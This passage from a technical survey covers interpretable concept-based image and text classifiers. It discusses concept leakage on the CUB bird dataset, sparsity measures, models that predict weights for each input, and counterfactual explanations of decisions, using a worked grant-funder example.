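A concept score can agree with annotators' labels and still be based on the wrong evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) by changing parts of an image. The score for "tail colour" should respond to changes in the tail but not to changes elsewhere.

Raman and colleagues used artificial images with squares and triangles at fixed positions. They chose each shape independently, so one shape did not predict another, and the networks learned to identify every shape perfectly. The researchers then searched for the change outside a shape's own region that moved its concept score the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes moved scores by an average of at least 0.4 in every network and more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

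This is a harsh test, because the search can produce images unlike any the network was trained on. A seven-layer network behaved much as one would want on more ordinary images, in which shapes were simply blacked out. Covering a shape changed its concept score by 0.50 on average, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.05.

Networks trained on real photographs did worse on the milder test. On CUB, covering the relevant part of the bird changed the concept scores by 0.113, compared with 0.107 for an irrelevant part. For a label-free model, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. In one example, hiding a bird's tail did not affect the prediction of its tail colour, which the model could apparently infer from the rest of the bird. The gap between relevant and irrelevant parts was wider for photographs of everyday scenes, at 0.144 against 0.095.

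Better data can prevent some of this. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained models on images of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the cards varied freely, most concepts had 70 to 80 per cent of their positive relevance on the right card. In another version of the dataset, each class was a fixed hand, so the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. The model still identified 99.99 per cent of concepts correctly, but for most concepts the relevance did not fall on the right card. The four of clubs was an exception, probably because it appeared in two hands.

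The cards are an easy case, with exact labels and nothing hidden. But the results on them suggest that the problem isn't inherent in concept bottleneck models, and that it gets worse when concepts always occur together, as they do in many real datasets. Raman and colleagues similarly found that training on more combinations of concepts made concept scores more stable on ordinary images.

### Where does the accuracy on birds come from?

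CUB, the usual test dataset for these models, resembles the fixed hands of cards because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. They chose the labels by majority vote to reduce noise in the original annotations, so a young woodpecker with a brown head is labelled "red head" if most photographs of its species show one.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species labels with what annotators had marked in each photograph. The two agreed on about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs, and on only 84 per cent of the pairs the annotators were certain about. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82 per cent against the species labels. The concept bottleneck models that Saralajew and colleagues tested scored about 95 per cent, which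 they think is possible only if a model predicts concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

They also trained classifiers on the annotators' marks for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while common concept bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, 37.5 per cent is not a strict upper limit. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and an image model may legitimately detect shades of a concept that a yes/no mark loses. But the gap is large enough to ask what information the models use besides the named concepts.

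The prediction may bypass the concept scores. This can happen in a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score and passes the vectors to the final classifier. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores of trained models, first using the unrounded scores and then rounding them to yes or no.

| Model and training labels | Its own accuracy | From its concept scores | From rounded scores |
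|---|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck, species labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| concept embedding, species labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| concept bottleneck, labels per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| concept embedding, labels per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

When each photograph has its own labels, the concept embedding model loses 15 points if a classifier uses only its concept scores, so a chart of those scores can't fully explain the model's predictions. The gaps are much smaller for the ordinary concept bottleneck model and may only reflect differences in how the two final classifiers were fitted.

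The last column shows leakage working differently than the two woodpeckers suggested. With species labels, rounding the scores loses less than one point, so the decimals hold little of the information about the species. Each species has a unique list of concept labels, so a correct list of yeses and noes is enough to identify the species, and for the young woodpecker the leaked information is the "yes" itself.

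To find out where this information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph. A linear classifier identified 72 per cent of the birds using concept scores from a network that could use the whole image. With patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels, this fell to 43, 32 and 16 per cent. Small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise, which must explain some of the decline, since concept accuracy fell from 95.8 to 76.2 per cent. The networks may also differ in more than patch size. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence about the mechanism, not as an exact breakdown of the accuracy.

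Small patches also make it easy to see which part of the bird a concept score depends on. With concepts labelled by species, the decisive patch was near the correct body part for 80 per cent of head concepts, but only 18 per cent of body concepts and 1 per cent of tail concepts. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which identifies the species well. Labelling each photograph separately raised the figure to 46 per cent for body concepts, but only 8 per cent for tail concepts.

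In a last test, they blurred the part of the image that a concept names. The concept embedding model's concept scores fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases. Someone who compared the concept scores before and after the blurring would find almost nothing to explain the new prediction.

### How many concepts make up a decision?

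Limiting the number of concepts behind a prediction leaves less room for leakage. It also makes explanations shorter. De Santis and colleagues describe two ways of counting. The number of effective concepts, or NEC, which they credit to Srivastava and colleagues, is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \#\{i : w_{ki}\neq 0\}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{ki}$ is the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$. This is a global measure, since one can calculate it without looking at a single image.

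Their own measure, the number of contributing concepts or NCC, starts from one image. Let $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots \ge u_K$ be the absolute values of the concepts' contributions to one class score, from the largest to the smallest. One counts how many are needed to reach a chosen share $\tau$ of their total:

$$q = \min\{\,r : u_1 + \dots + u_r \ge \tau\,(u_1 + \dots + u_K)\,\}$$

The count $q$ is local because it depends on the image's concept scores as well as the weights. The funder's classifier has four non-zero weights for every applicant, but with centred contributions, reaching a 90 per cent share takes three concepts for Applicant 1 and all four for Applicant 2.

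The published NCC averages $q$ over all images and classes, usually with a share of 95 per cent, so some decisions can depend on many more than five concepts even when the NCC is 5. If the share is 100 per cent and no standardised concept score is exactly zero, NCC equals NEC.

De Santis and colleagues prefer NCC because limiting the number of weights also limits how many concepts the model can use. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Photographs of pineapples may show them peeled or growing in a field, so the class may need many concepts even if each photograph needs only a few.

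Without such a limit, a chart of the top five concepts can omit most of the score. Suppose five concepts contribute +0.6 each, 60 contribute +0.05 each, and 140 contribute −0.05 each. The five concepts in the chart add up to +3.0 and the other 200 to −4.0. If the starting value is 0, the total is −1.0, and the classifier rejects the input even though the chart shows only positive contributions. The top five make up 23 per cent of the absolute contributions, and reaching 95 per cent would take 192 concepts.

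Adding a bar for the remaining concepts, as De Santis and colleagues do in their charts, would show the −4.0. For one photograph of a bridegroom, the five largest contributions run from +4.07 to +0.46, and the other 2,643 concepts together add 0.26. But the remainder can also be small because large contributions cancel out. NCC would detect these contributions because it uses absolute values.

A short chart can still contain poor reasons. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a version of VLG-CBM gave "NOT large black spider" a contribution of +0.88, its third largest.

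### A comparison at equal sparsity

Models with more contributing concepts have more room for leakage, so comparing accuracy alone would favour them. De Santis and colleagues therefore adjusted each model until its NCC was 5. They compared their mechanistic concept bottleneck model, trained on GPT-4.1's marks, with three others: the label-free model; VLG-CBM, which they altered to label every concept in all images; and DN-CBM, whose concepts are patterns inside CLIP, each named after the nearest text. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

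| Model at NCC 5 | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| mechanistic | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, altered | 69.1 | 64.6 | not run |
| label-free | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| DN-CBM | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

(The ordinary network has no limit on concepts, and DN-CBM had to use a CLIP network instead of the one behind the other models.)

The mechanistic model's advantage depends on this strict limit. Its lead over the altered VLG-CBM on CUB shrinks from 4.6 to 1.9 points when averaged over six limits from 5 to 30. Its real concepts are also clearly more accurate than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two are similar from about 10 upwards. Even at low limits, random words do much better than guessing, so a short explanation may still contain leakage.

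The comparison also doesn't show whether the mechanistic model's concept scores match their names. On CUB, the scores distinguish well between images with and without a concept, with an average AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this AUC measures agreement with GPT-4.1's annotations, which De Santis and colleagues found agreed with human annotations on only 69.5 per cent of images. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of 25 raised this to 74.0 per cent, but would increase the cost of annotating ImageNet from 370 to 9,250 dollars. Since the human annotations are noisy too, these figures don't establish how often GPT-4.1 was wrong.

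### What do the remedies cost?

Rounding concept scores to yes or no is the simplest remedy, and Almudévar and colleagues credit it to Havasi and colleagues (2022). It works for the two woodpeckers, whose scores differ only in the decimals. In the audit, rounding lowered the concept bottleneck model's accuracy by 5 points with labels per photograph. With species labels, it barely lowered accuracy, but it also removed almost none of the information about the species.

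Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty during training instead. For a yes/no concept, it pulls the score, before conversion to a probability, towards +3 if the label is "present" and −3 if it is "absent". Two birds with the same label should then get nearly the same score, whatever their species. At the strongest setting, accuracy on CUB fell from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent, and the leakage measure fell from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent. On MPI3D, leakage disappeared, but accuracy fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent because the concepts don't contain enough information to identify the object's shape. Concept accuracy on CUB hardly changed, which suggests that the penalty mostly removed other information. The penalty doesn't depend on which part of the image a concept score comes from, and it can't correct a wrong label.

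Labelling each photograph separately corrects the labels, but it lowered the audited concept bottleneck model's accuracy at classifying birds from 72.6 per cent with species labels to 58.2 per cent. Forcing the model to use small patches reduced accuracy even more, and it still predicted tails from heads when the labels described the species. Raman and colleagues tried shorter training, penalties on large weights and training on distorted images, but none of these made concept scores insensitive to irrelevant parts of their artificial images without reducing accuracy.

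Some of the lost accuracy may be worth keeping. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who argues that leakage can be necessary when the concepts are incomplete, provided it stays in its proper place. A doctor may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one restricted to ten named concepts. But the extra information shouldn't appear under the name of a concept that doesn't describe it. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one unnamed component to hold whatever the concepts leave out. A chart could then give this component its own bar to show how much of the score the named concepts don't explain.

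## Do weights or concepts chosen for each input explain better?

A named partner may matter a great deal in a proposal for a clinical trial and hardly at all in a proposal for a history book. The funder's classifier can't make this distinction, because its weight of 3.0 applies to every proposal. Some researchers have therefore built models that adapt the sum to the input. One approach uses a neural network to predict new weights for each input. The other keeps the weights fixed but uses only some of the concepts for each input.

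### Weights from a network

The first approach goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In their model, one network computes the concept scores of an input $x$ and another, usually larger, computes the weights:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,c_i(x)$$

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept scores and weights in this sum. If the weights were the same for every input, the model would be an ordinary linear classifier.

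Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. In an extreme case, a model has a single concept that always scores 1, so the concept's weight is the whole score and the explanation attributes every decision to that concept. They therefore ask for a small number of understandable concepts and for weights that change slowly from one input to the next.

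The extra flexibility can improve accuracy. On data from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the self-explaining network classified 82.0 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 78.5 per cent for logistic regression.

### Side effects that hardly count

LICEM, the linearly interpretable concept embedding model, applies the idea to text. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, use the language model Mixtral 8x7B to turn a text into a vector. A further layer computes a separate vector for each concept. From a concept's vector, a small network predicts its weight for every class, and another network predicts the constants from all the vectors together. The score for class $k$ is then

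$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}(x)\,c_j(x) + b_k(x)$$

Their main example is a drug review that mentions side effects but adds that most other medicines have them too. A classifier with fixed weights counts the side effects in full and labels the review negative. LICEM gives them a small weight and the drug's effectiveness a larger one, so it labels the review positive. In another review, the drug cleared up an infection but not the cough, and the patient had stomach cramps and diarrhoea for two weeks. LICEM gives side effects much more weight than effectiveness in this case and labels the review negative.

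Both sets of weights match how a person would read the reviews. But the explanation shows only a small bar for side effects and leaves out the review's remark about other medicines. A reader can't tell from the bar whether the network responded to that remark or to something else in the text. A classifier with fixed weights could make the same distinction if it had another concept, such as "side effects usual for this type of medicine", and its chart would then show the reason.

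With human concept labels, LICEM classified 66.8 per cent of the drug reviews correctly, compared with 34.6 per cent for a linear classifier with fixed weights. Much of this gap is probably due to poor training of the fixed-weight model. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of ten points across runs, and a decision tree restricted to the same two concepts, effectiveness and side effects, reached 47.2 per cent.

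The comparison is fairer when Mixtral answers yes or no for each concept, because both models then receive identical concept scores. In that version, LICEM classified 65.9 per cent of the drug reviews correctly, compared with 47.4 per cent for the model with fixed weights. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications on other texts.

| Texts | Concepts | Classes | Fixed weights | LICEM | Network without concepts |
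|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 4 | 2 | 85.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| restaurant reviews | 4 | 3 | 82.7 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| general questions | 6 | 50 | 45.7 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| bank customers' queries | 4 | 77 | 7.9 | 89.3 | 91.8 |

The four concepts in the last row are the mention of a transaction, the description of a problem, a reference to an account and a request for help. Four yes/no answers have only 16 possible combinations, so a fixed rule that uses only these answers can identify at most 16 of the 77 kinds of query. LICEM classifies nine out of ten queries correctly, so the information that separates most of them must enter through the predicted weights and constants.

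For example, a customer whose card hasn't arrived and one whose transfer has failed may both describe a problem and ask for help. LICEM can separate them by giving "description of a problem" a large weight for a different class for each query. Both charts would then show the same concept as the main reason, although it can't be what distinguishes the two queries. The weights here leak information about the class, as concept scores can.

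LICEM's predictions still depend on the concept scores. When De Santis, Bich and colleagues replaced predicted scores with the annotators' labels, its accuracy rose. They also asked 46 people to choose between two explanations of restaurant reviews, one giving LICEM's contributions and the other giving the logical rules of another model, DCR. Nearly 80 per cent of the machine learning experts found LICEM's more plausible. Participants could usually work out the model's prediction from its explanation. The study didn't include fixed weights, so it can't show whether predicted weights explain better. A plausible explanation may also misrepresent what the network responded to.

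### One score, many explanations

With fixed weights, a contribution of 2.7 from a named partner means that the concept score was 0.9, because the weight is always 3.0. If a network predicts the weight, 2.7 may be 3.0 times 0.9 or 9.0 times 0.3. More generally, one can multiply the weight by any positive number $k(x)$, which may differ for every input, and divide the concept score by the same number:

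$$w_i(x)\,c_i(x) = \big(k(x)\,w_i(x)\big)\,\frac{c_i(x)}{k(x)}$$

Every contribution and every decision stays the same, so unless something else determines the scale, a reader can't conclude from a weight of 9.0 that partners matter a great deal, or from a concept score of 0.3 that the partnership is weak.

In LICEM, concept labels or Mixtral's answers tie the concept scores to values between 0 and 1. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that also kept the weights between −1 and 1. That rules out a weight of 9.0, but the same contribution could still come from 0.9 times 0.3 or 0.3 times 0.9. Self-explaining networks can also learn concepts without labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrate such a concept with the inputs that score highest on it, which helps a reader guess its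 meaning but doesn't show how much of it a score of 0.3 represents.

Even when the concept scores are fixed, many sets of weights give the same total. Each column of weights below gives Applicant 1 her score of −0.9 when combined with the funder's constant of −2.0.

| Concept | Her concept score | Funder's weights | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| named partner | 0.9 | +3.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
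| detailed budget | 0.2 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| prior award | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| vague aims | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0 | +2.0 |

Under the second set of weights, her vague aims made no difference. Under the third, they helped her and her partner counted against her. A classifier with fixed weights couldn't adopt either set without changing other applicants' scores, but a network can predict either one for her alone without changing any other decision. Different fixed weights can produce the same outputs only when concepts are correlated, whereas predicted weights can vary in this way for every input.

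Each set of weights would correctly describe the sum in the model that used it. But those models would all make the same decisions, so the explanation depends on details of training that don't affect any applicant.

A predicted weight may also fail to show how the prediction responds to a change in the concept score, because the weight can change too. Suppose the network gives "named partner" a weight of $4 - 3c$, where $c$ is its concept score. At a concept score of 0.9, the weight is 1.3 and the contribution is 1.17. At 1.0, the weight and the contribution are both 1.0. Raising the concept score therefore lowers the contribution even though the weight is positive, which can't happen with fixed weights.

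### A penalty that pulls the weights back

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola address this last problem during training. If the concepts are the inputs themselves, the rate at which the score changes with concept $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial c_i} = w_i + \sum_j c_j\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial c_i}$$

The first term is the weight that the explanation reports. The second comes from the changes in all the weights, and the explanation doesn't show it. Their penalty measures the size of this second part, so training makes the reported weight approximate the true rate of change. When another network computes the concepts, the penalty compares how the score changes with the raw input and how it would change if the weights stayed constant:

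$$\Big\|\nabla_x s(x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\,\nabla_x c_i(x)\Big\|$$

A factor $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to classification errors. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.1 per cent without the penalty and 98.7 per cent at the strongest setting. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, stronger penalties overall increased stability and lowered accuracy, although a mild penalty often improved accuracy.

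The penalty also pulls against the purpose of the model. Suppose that the concepts are the inputs and the penalty is exactly zero everywhere, so that each weight equals the true rate of change. If we shrink all the concept scores by a common factor $t$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,s(tc) = \sum_i c_i\,w_i(tc) = \frac{s(tc)}{t}$$

The score therefore shrinks in proportion to $t$, so the weights at $tc$ are the same as at $c$. As $t$ goes to 0, every input approaches the same point, where all concept scores are zero. If the weights are continuous at that point, they must be the same for every input, and the model is an ordinary linear classifier. In practice the penalty is never exactly zero, so the model lies somewhere between a linear classifier and an unconstrained network, depending on $\lambda$.

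### Do similar inputs get similar weights?

Two applicants with nearly identical proposals would reasonably expect nearly identical explanations. To test this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the input $x'$ whose weights differ most, relative to the difference in concept scores:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x'\text{ near }x}\; \frac{\|w(x)-w(x')\|}{\|c(x)-c(x')\|}$$

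A low value means the explanations are stable. In one example from COMPAS, two people differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American. The model trained with the penalty gave them more consistent explanations than the one trained without it. On handwritten digits, the unpenalised model's explanations varied and sometimes contradicted each other after slight changes to the same image.

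Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also report that their networks were consistently and substantially more stable than SHAP, LIME and other methods that explain a finished model. The comparison favours their networks because it measures the stability of weights for their networks but of contributions for SHAP, and contributions change whenever the concept scores do. On the funder's classifier, the same measure would give the weights a perfect $\hat L$ of 0 and the centred contributions 3.0, the largest weight, although both describe the same linear model. Part of the reported advantage may therefore come from comparing weights with contributions.

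Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the weights of neighbouring inputs to differ only in proportion to how much their concept scores differ. Two similar drug reviews that both mention side effects and effectiveness would then need similar weights, even if only one adds that other medicines are no better. LICEM is useful because it can treat those two reviews differently. Its penalties favour small weights, which shorten the explanation, and small constants, which keep the constant from dominating the score. Neither penalty limits how much the weights can change between two similar texts. Adding such a limit would probably make LICEM much less accurate on the bank queries, where many different requests share the same four answers.

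### Fixed weights, fewer concepts

The second approach avoids most of these problems by leaving the weights alone. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, extract concepts from a trained image network by looking for patterns that recur in its activations. Before the linear classifier, each concept score passes through a gate:

$$\pi_i = \max(0,\; c_i - o_i)$$

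Training sets the offset $o_i$ once for each concept, together with the weights. If a concept scores below its offset, its value becomes 0 and it drops out of the sum for every class. A penalty on the values that pass through the gates keeps the number of such values small.

When the model selected concepts for each ImageNet image, it used an average of 21 of the 3,000 available and was 79.0 per cent accurate. Without this selection, it used practically all 3,000 and was 79.6 per cent accurate. The original network reached 80.9 per cent. Selection removed a smaller share of the concepts on the 200 bird species, where the model used about 81 of 200 per image.

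The offset acts as a reference point in only one direction. Suppose the funder uses this method with its old weights, a constant of −1.0, and offsets equal to the average concept scores.

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| named partner | +1.2 | 0 |
| detailed budget | 0 | +0.6 |
| prior award | 0 | 0 |
| vague aims | −1.25 | 0 |
| constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Score** | **−1.05** | **−0.4** |

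The two applicants now receive short and quite different explanations. Applicant 1's identifies her vague aims, which is useful. Applicant 2's contains a single bar, for a good budget, even though the funder rejects her. She lacks a partner, but the chart can't show a missing concept, and the shortfall is hidden in the constant. The method therefore works better for decisions that depend on what is present, such as recognising a goldfinch by its yellow plumage, than for rejections based on something missing.

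The charts also need care, because Schrodi and colleagues define a concept's contribution as its weight times its score before the gate, whereas the classifier adds the weight times the score after the gate, $w_i\pi_i$. By their definition, the partner concept would contribute 2.7 for Applicant 1, although it adds only 1.2 to her score. If the charts used $w_i\pi_i$ instead, the bars and the constant would add up to the total.

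### Stopping when the classifier is confident

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) chooses concepts first for the task and then for each input. It starts with a large pool of patterns from a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary network trained for the task, called the teacher. Each round finds the inputs on which the current concept model differs most from the teacher, and the regions of those inputs that are important for the teacher's prediction but not for the concept model's. It then adds whichever pattern active in those regions best accounts for the remaining difference. For example, one round added a toothed chain, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

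Across six image datasets, the resulting models used an average of 145 concepts and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. They needed 34 concepts to distinguish ten easily separated classes of object, but 447 to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion, where their accuracy was still 2.2 points below the teacher's.

The order in which the concepts were added determines how many a single input uses. At each step of the final training, Stammer and colleagues pick a random position in the order and set all later concepts to zero, so the classifier learns to work whether it has the first five concepts or the first fifty. For a new image, it can add concepts one at a time in this order and stop once the probability of the leading class passes a threshold. A photograph of a gorilla took two concepts to pass 90 per cent, and one of a boxer dog took three. A polar bear took five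 to pass 50 per cent and 14 to reach 95.

The main text's only evidence that difficult inputs use more concepts is these three photographs, which is weaker than its evidence that the whole set can be small. The classifier also uses concepts in the same order for every input, so it may stop before reaching one that would settle a particular case. Suppose the funder reads its concepts in the order partner, budget, vague aims and prior award, and stops at 70 per cent confidence. Applicant 1's score after two concepts is −2.0 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, a probability of 0.75, so the funder accepts her without looking at her aims. The short explanation is accurate, since her aims played no part, but the funder would have rejected her using the full sum. Training on shortened lists should make such reversals less common, though it can't rule them out.

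Concepts are also selected for bringing the model closer to the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher recognises cows by the grass around them, the concept model will probably do so too. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a person can find such shortcuts more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands.

### A rule that people can check in advance

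The funder can publish its fixed weights before anyone applies. Applicants then know that a higher partner score never counts against them and that two proposals with the same concept scores get the same result. Gates preserve both guarantees because the offsets are fixed and raising a concept score never lowers the value that passes through the gate.

A model that predicts weights for each input can treat inputs with identical concept scores differently, and LICEM must do so for some bank queries to reach its accuracy on them. A funder with such a model could publish the range of weights that past applicants received, but if the partner's weight ranged from −1 to 3, a new applicant would learn little about her own case.

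Fixed weights are also easier to correct. Schrodi and colleagues describe a photograph of an electric ray that their model classified as a stingray, with a score of 1.97 for stingray and 1.65 for electric ray. The concept "blue dotted ray skin" had a weight of 0.68 for stingray and 0.36 for electric ray. They asked GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, to suggest new weights for errors like this one. The suggested changes were often too large and caused mistakes on other images, so they searched for a smaller change in the same direction. Edits can have such side effects because all images share the same weights, but one can measure them by running the edited classifier on other images. If a network instead predicts the weights for each image, changing a weight permanently means retraining that network, whose own parameters don't correspond to named concepts.

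## Which concepts would have changed the decision?

The funder rejects Applicant 1 at −0.9, and it would also have rejected her at −0.1 or −9. Contributions explain why her score is −0.9, but the decision depends only on whether the score reaches the threshold. A concept can therefore change the score a lot without changing the decision, or change it very little and decide a close case.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing single features inside an aircraft classifier lowered the correct class's score by less than 0.1 on average but changed no predictions.

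The decision may also be about something other than what the model predicts. A bank's model predicts who will default, but the bank decides whom to lend to, and it may accept a risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore explain the decision directly, with what they call a counterfactual explanation.

### Causal and irreducible

A counterfactual explanation, in their definition, is a set of inputs that meets two conditions. It is causal, which means that replacing the inputs in the set with chosen values changes the decision. It is also irreducible, which means that replacing only some of them does not. If $C(x)$ is the decision for input $x$, and $x_E$ is the same input with the set $E$ replaced, the conditions are

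$$C(x_E) \neq C(x), \qquad C(x_{E'}) = C(x)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

"Causal" here refers only to how the inputs affect the system's output. Martens and Provost gave an explanation of this kind when they removed six words from an adult web page by setting their values to zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues allow any replacement value that makes sense for the application, such as the population average.

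Setting the funder's concept scores to their averages gives the following totals.

| Set to the average | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| named partner | −2.1 | **0.8** |
| detailed budget | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| prior award | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| vague aims | **0.35** | −0.65 |
| detailed budget and prior award | **0.2** | −0.7 |

Applicant 1's rejection has two explanations. The funder would have accepted her if her aims had been no vaguer than average, or if both her budget and her record of awards had been average. Changing only the budget or only the awards would not have been enough. The decision on Applicant 2 has one explanation, the named partner. The two applicants' explanations share no concept, even though the same four weights apply to both.

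Applicant 1's partner made the second-largest contribution to her score, +1.2, but it is in neither explanation because it counted in her favour.

### Finding the explanations

One can try every combination of four concepts, but twenty concepts have over a million combinations, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues try the promising ones first. Their procedure keeps a list of concept sets, initially just the empty set, and repeats three steps up to 30 times.

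1. It takes from the list the set whose replacement most weakens the case for the current decision.
2. If the decision stays the same, it adds each remaining feature to the set in turn and puts the larger sets on the list, leaving out any that contain an explanation it has already found.
3. If the decision changes, it looks for a smaller set inside this one that also changes it, and records the result.

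For Applicant 1, the first round puts the four single concepts on the list. "Vague aims" gives the highest total, 0.35, and becomes the first explanation. The budget comes next, but its total of −0.1 is too low to change the decision, so the procedure adds the award. This brings the total to 0.2 and gives the second explanation. Every other set either contains one of these two explanations or fails to change the decision.

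A linear score makes all this much simpler, since replacing a concept has the same effect whatever else one replaces. Let $r_i$ be the replacement value for concept $i$ and $T$ the threshold. For a rejected applicant, the replacement gains

$$g_i = w_i(r_i - c_i)$$

points, and she is $T - s$ points short. A set $E$ is an explanation exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in E} g_i \;\ge\; T-s \;>\; \sum_{i\in E} g_i - \min_{i\in E} g_i$$

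The left-hand inequality makes the set causal, and the right-hand one makes it irreducible, because if the gains can't close the gap without the smallest one, they can't close it without any larger one either. Adding the gains from largest to smallest until they close the gap gives a smallest explanation.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same sorting works for the related problem of finding sets of features that guarantee the current prediction whatever values the other features take. It also shows how to list all such sets with only a short wait between them. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) finds one minimal set of features that could change a decision, using a number of classifier runs proportional to the number of features. Its method applies to any model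 in which raising a feature never lowers the output, including a linear score after reversing the concepts with negative weights.

A classifier with many classes has a separate gap for each rival. Replacing the concepts in $E$ makes class $l$ overtake the chosen class $k$ when

$$\sum_{i\in E}(w_{li}-w_{ki})(r_i-c_i) \;>\; s_k - s_l$$

For a bird classifier with 200 species, one can do the sorting once for each of the 199 other species, and the shortest result is a smallest change that stops the model from choosing $k$. Finding a smallest change that makes the model choose a particular new species is harder, because that species has to outscore all the others, and a concept that helps it against one rival may hurt it against another.

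### The same contributions, different decisions

If the funder replaces concepts with their averages, the gains are the centred contributions with the sign reversed. Those contributions, the score and the threshold are therefore enough to work out every counterfactual explanation of a linear classifier. But people also apply SHAP to the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, which loses information that the contributions to the score contain.

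For example, a classifier could have the score $A_1 + A_2$. If both concepts are present, each has the value 1, and the replacement value is 0.

| Threshold | Shapley values for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | both concepts together |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | either concept alone |

With a threshold of 1, the decision becomes yes as soon as one learns about either concept. With a threshold of 2, it becomes yes only after one learns about both. Each concept gets half the credit in both cases, but removing just one of them changes the decision only when the threshold is 2. When the threshold is 1, both have to be removed.

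Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue against importance weights using three artificial examples, all of which multiply features together. In one, the feature with the largest Shapley value for the score (10, against 6 for each of the others) can't affect the decision. In another, a feature has a Shapley value of zero for the decision even though replacing it alone would change the decision.

Neither can happen with a linear score. If a decision has any explanations, the concept with the largest gain belongs to at least one, because the sorting begins with it. A concept that supports a decision doesn't work against it in any combination of concepts, so its effects can't cancel out to zero. The ambiguity in the table still applies to linear scores, because it requires only a threshold.

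A threshold can also produce a mismatch in the other direction, where a concept gets credit for a decision but belongs to no counterfactual explanation of it. The Shapley values for Applicant 2's rejection are 11/12 for her partner, 1/4 for her lack of an award, and −1/12 each for her budget and her aims. The award gets 1/4 because learning about it first lowers the expected score from 0.25 to −0.05, which turns an acceptance into a rejection. With her other scores unchanged, however, an average award score would still leave her at −0.1. An average partner alone would get her accepted, so no counterfactual explanation includes the award.

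### Four loans

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on 71,938 three-year loans at 13 per cent interest from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained a logistic regression on 70 per cent of the loans to predict default from 12 features, and simulated a lender that denied credit to anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 23 per cent. For four denied loans, they computed SHAP values for the decision and counterfactual explanations, using averages as replacement values.

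The loan amount had the highest SHAP value for all four loans, and the borrowers behind Loan 1 and Loan 4 would have learned much the same thing from the SHAP values. But Loan 1 had 6 counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15, and the only one they shared was the loan amount. A low income was enough to explain the denial of Loan 4, but for Loan 1 it explained the denial only in combination with other factors, such as a short credit history.

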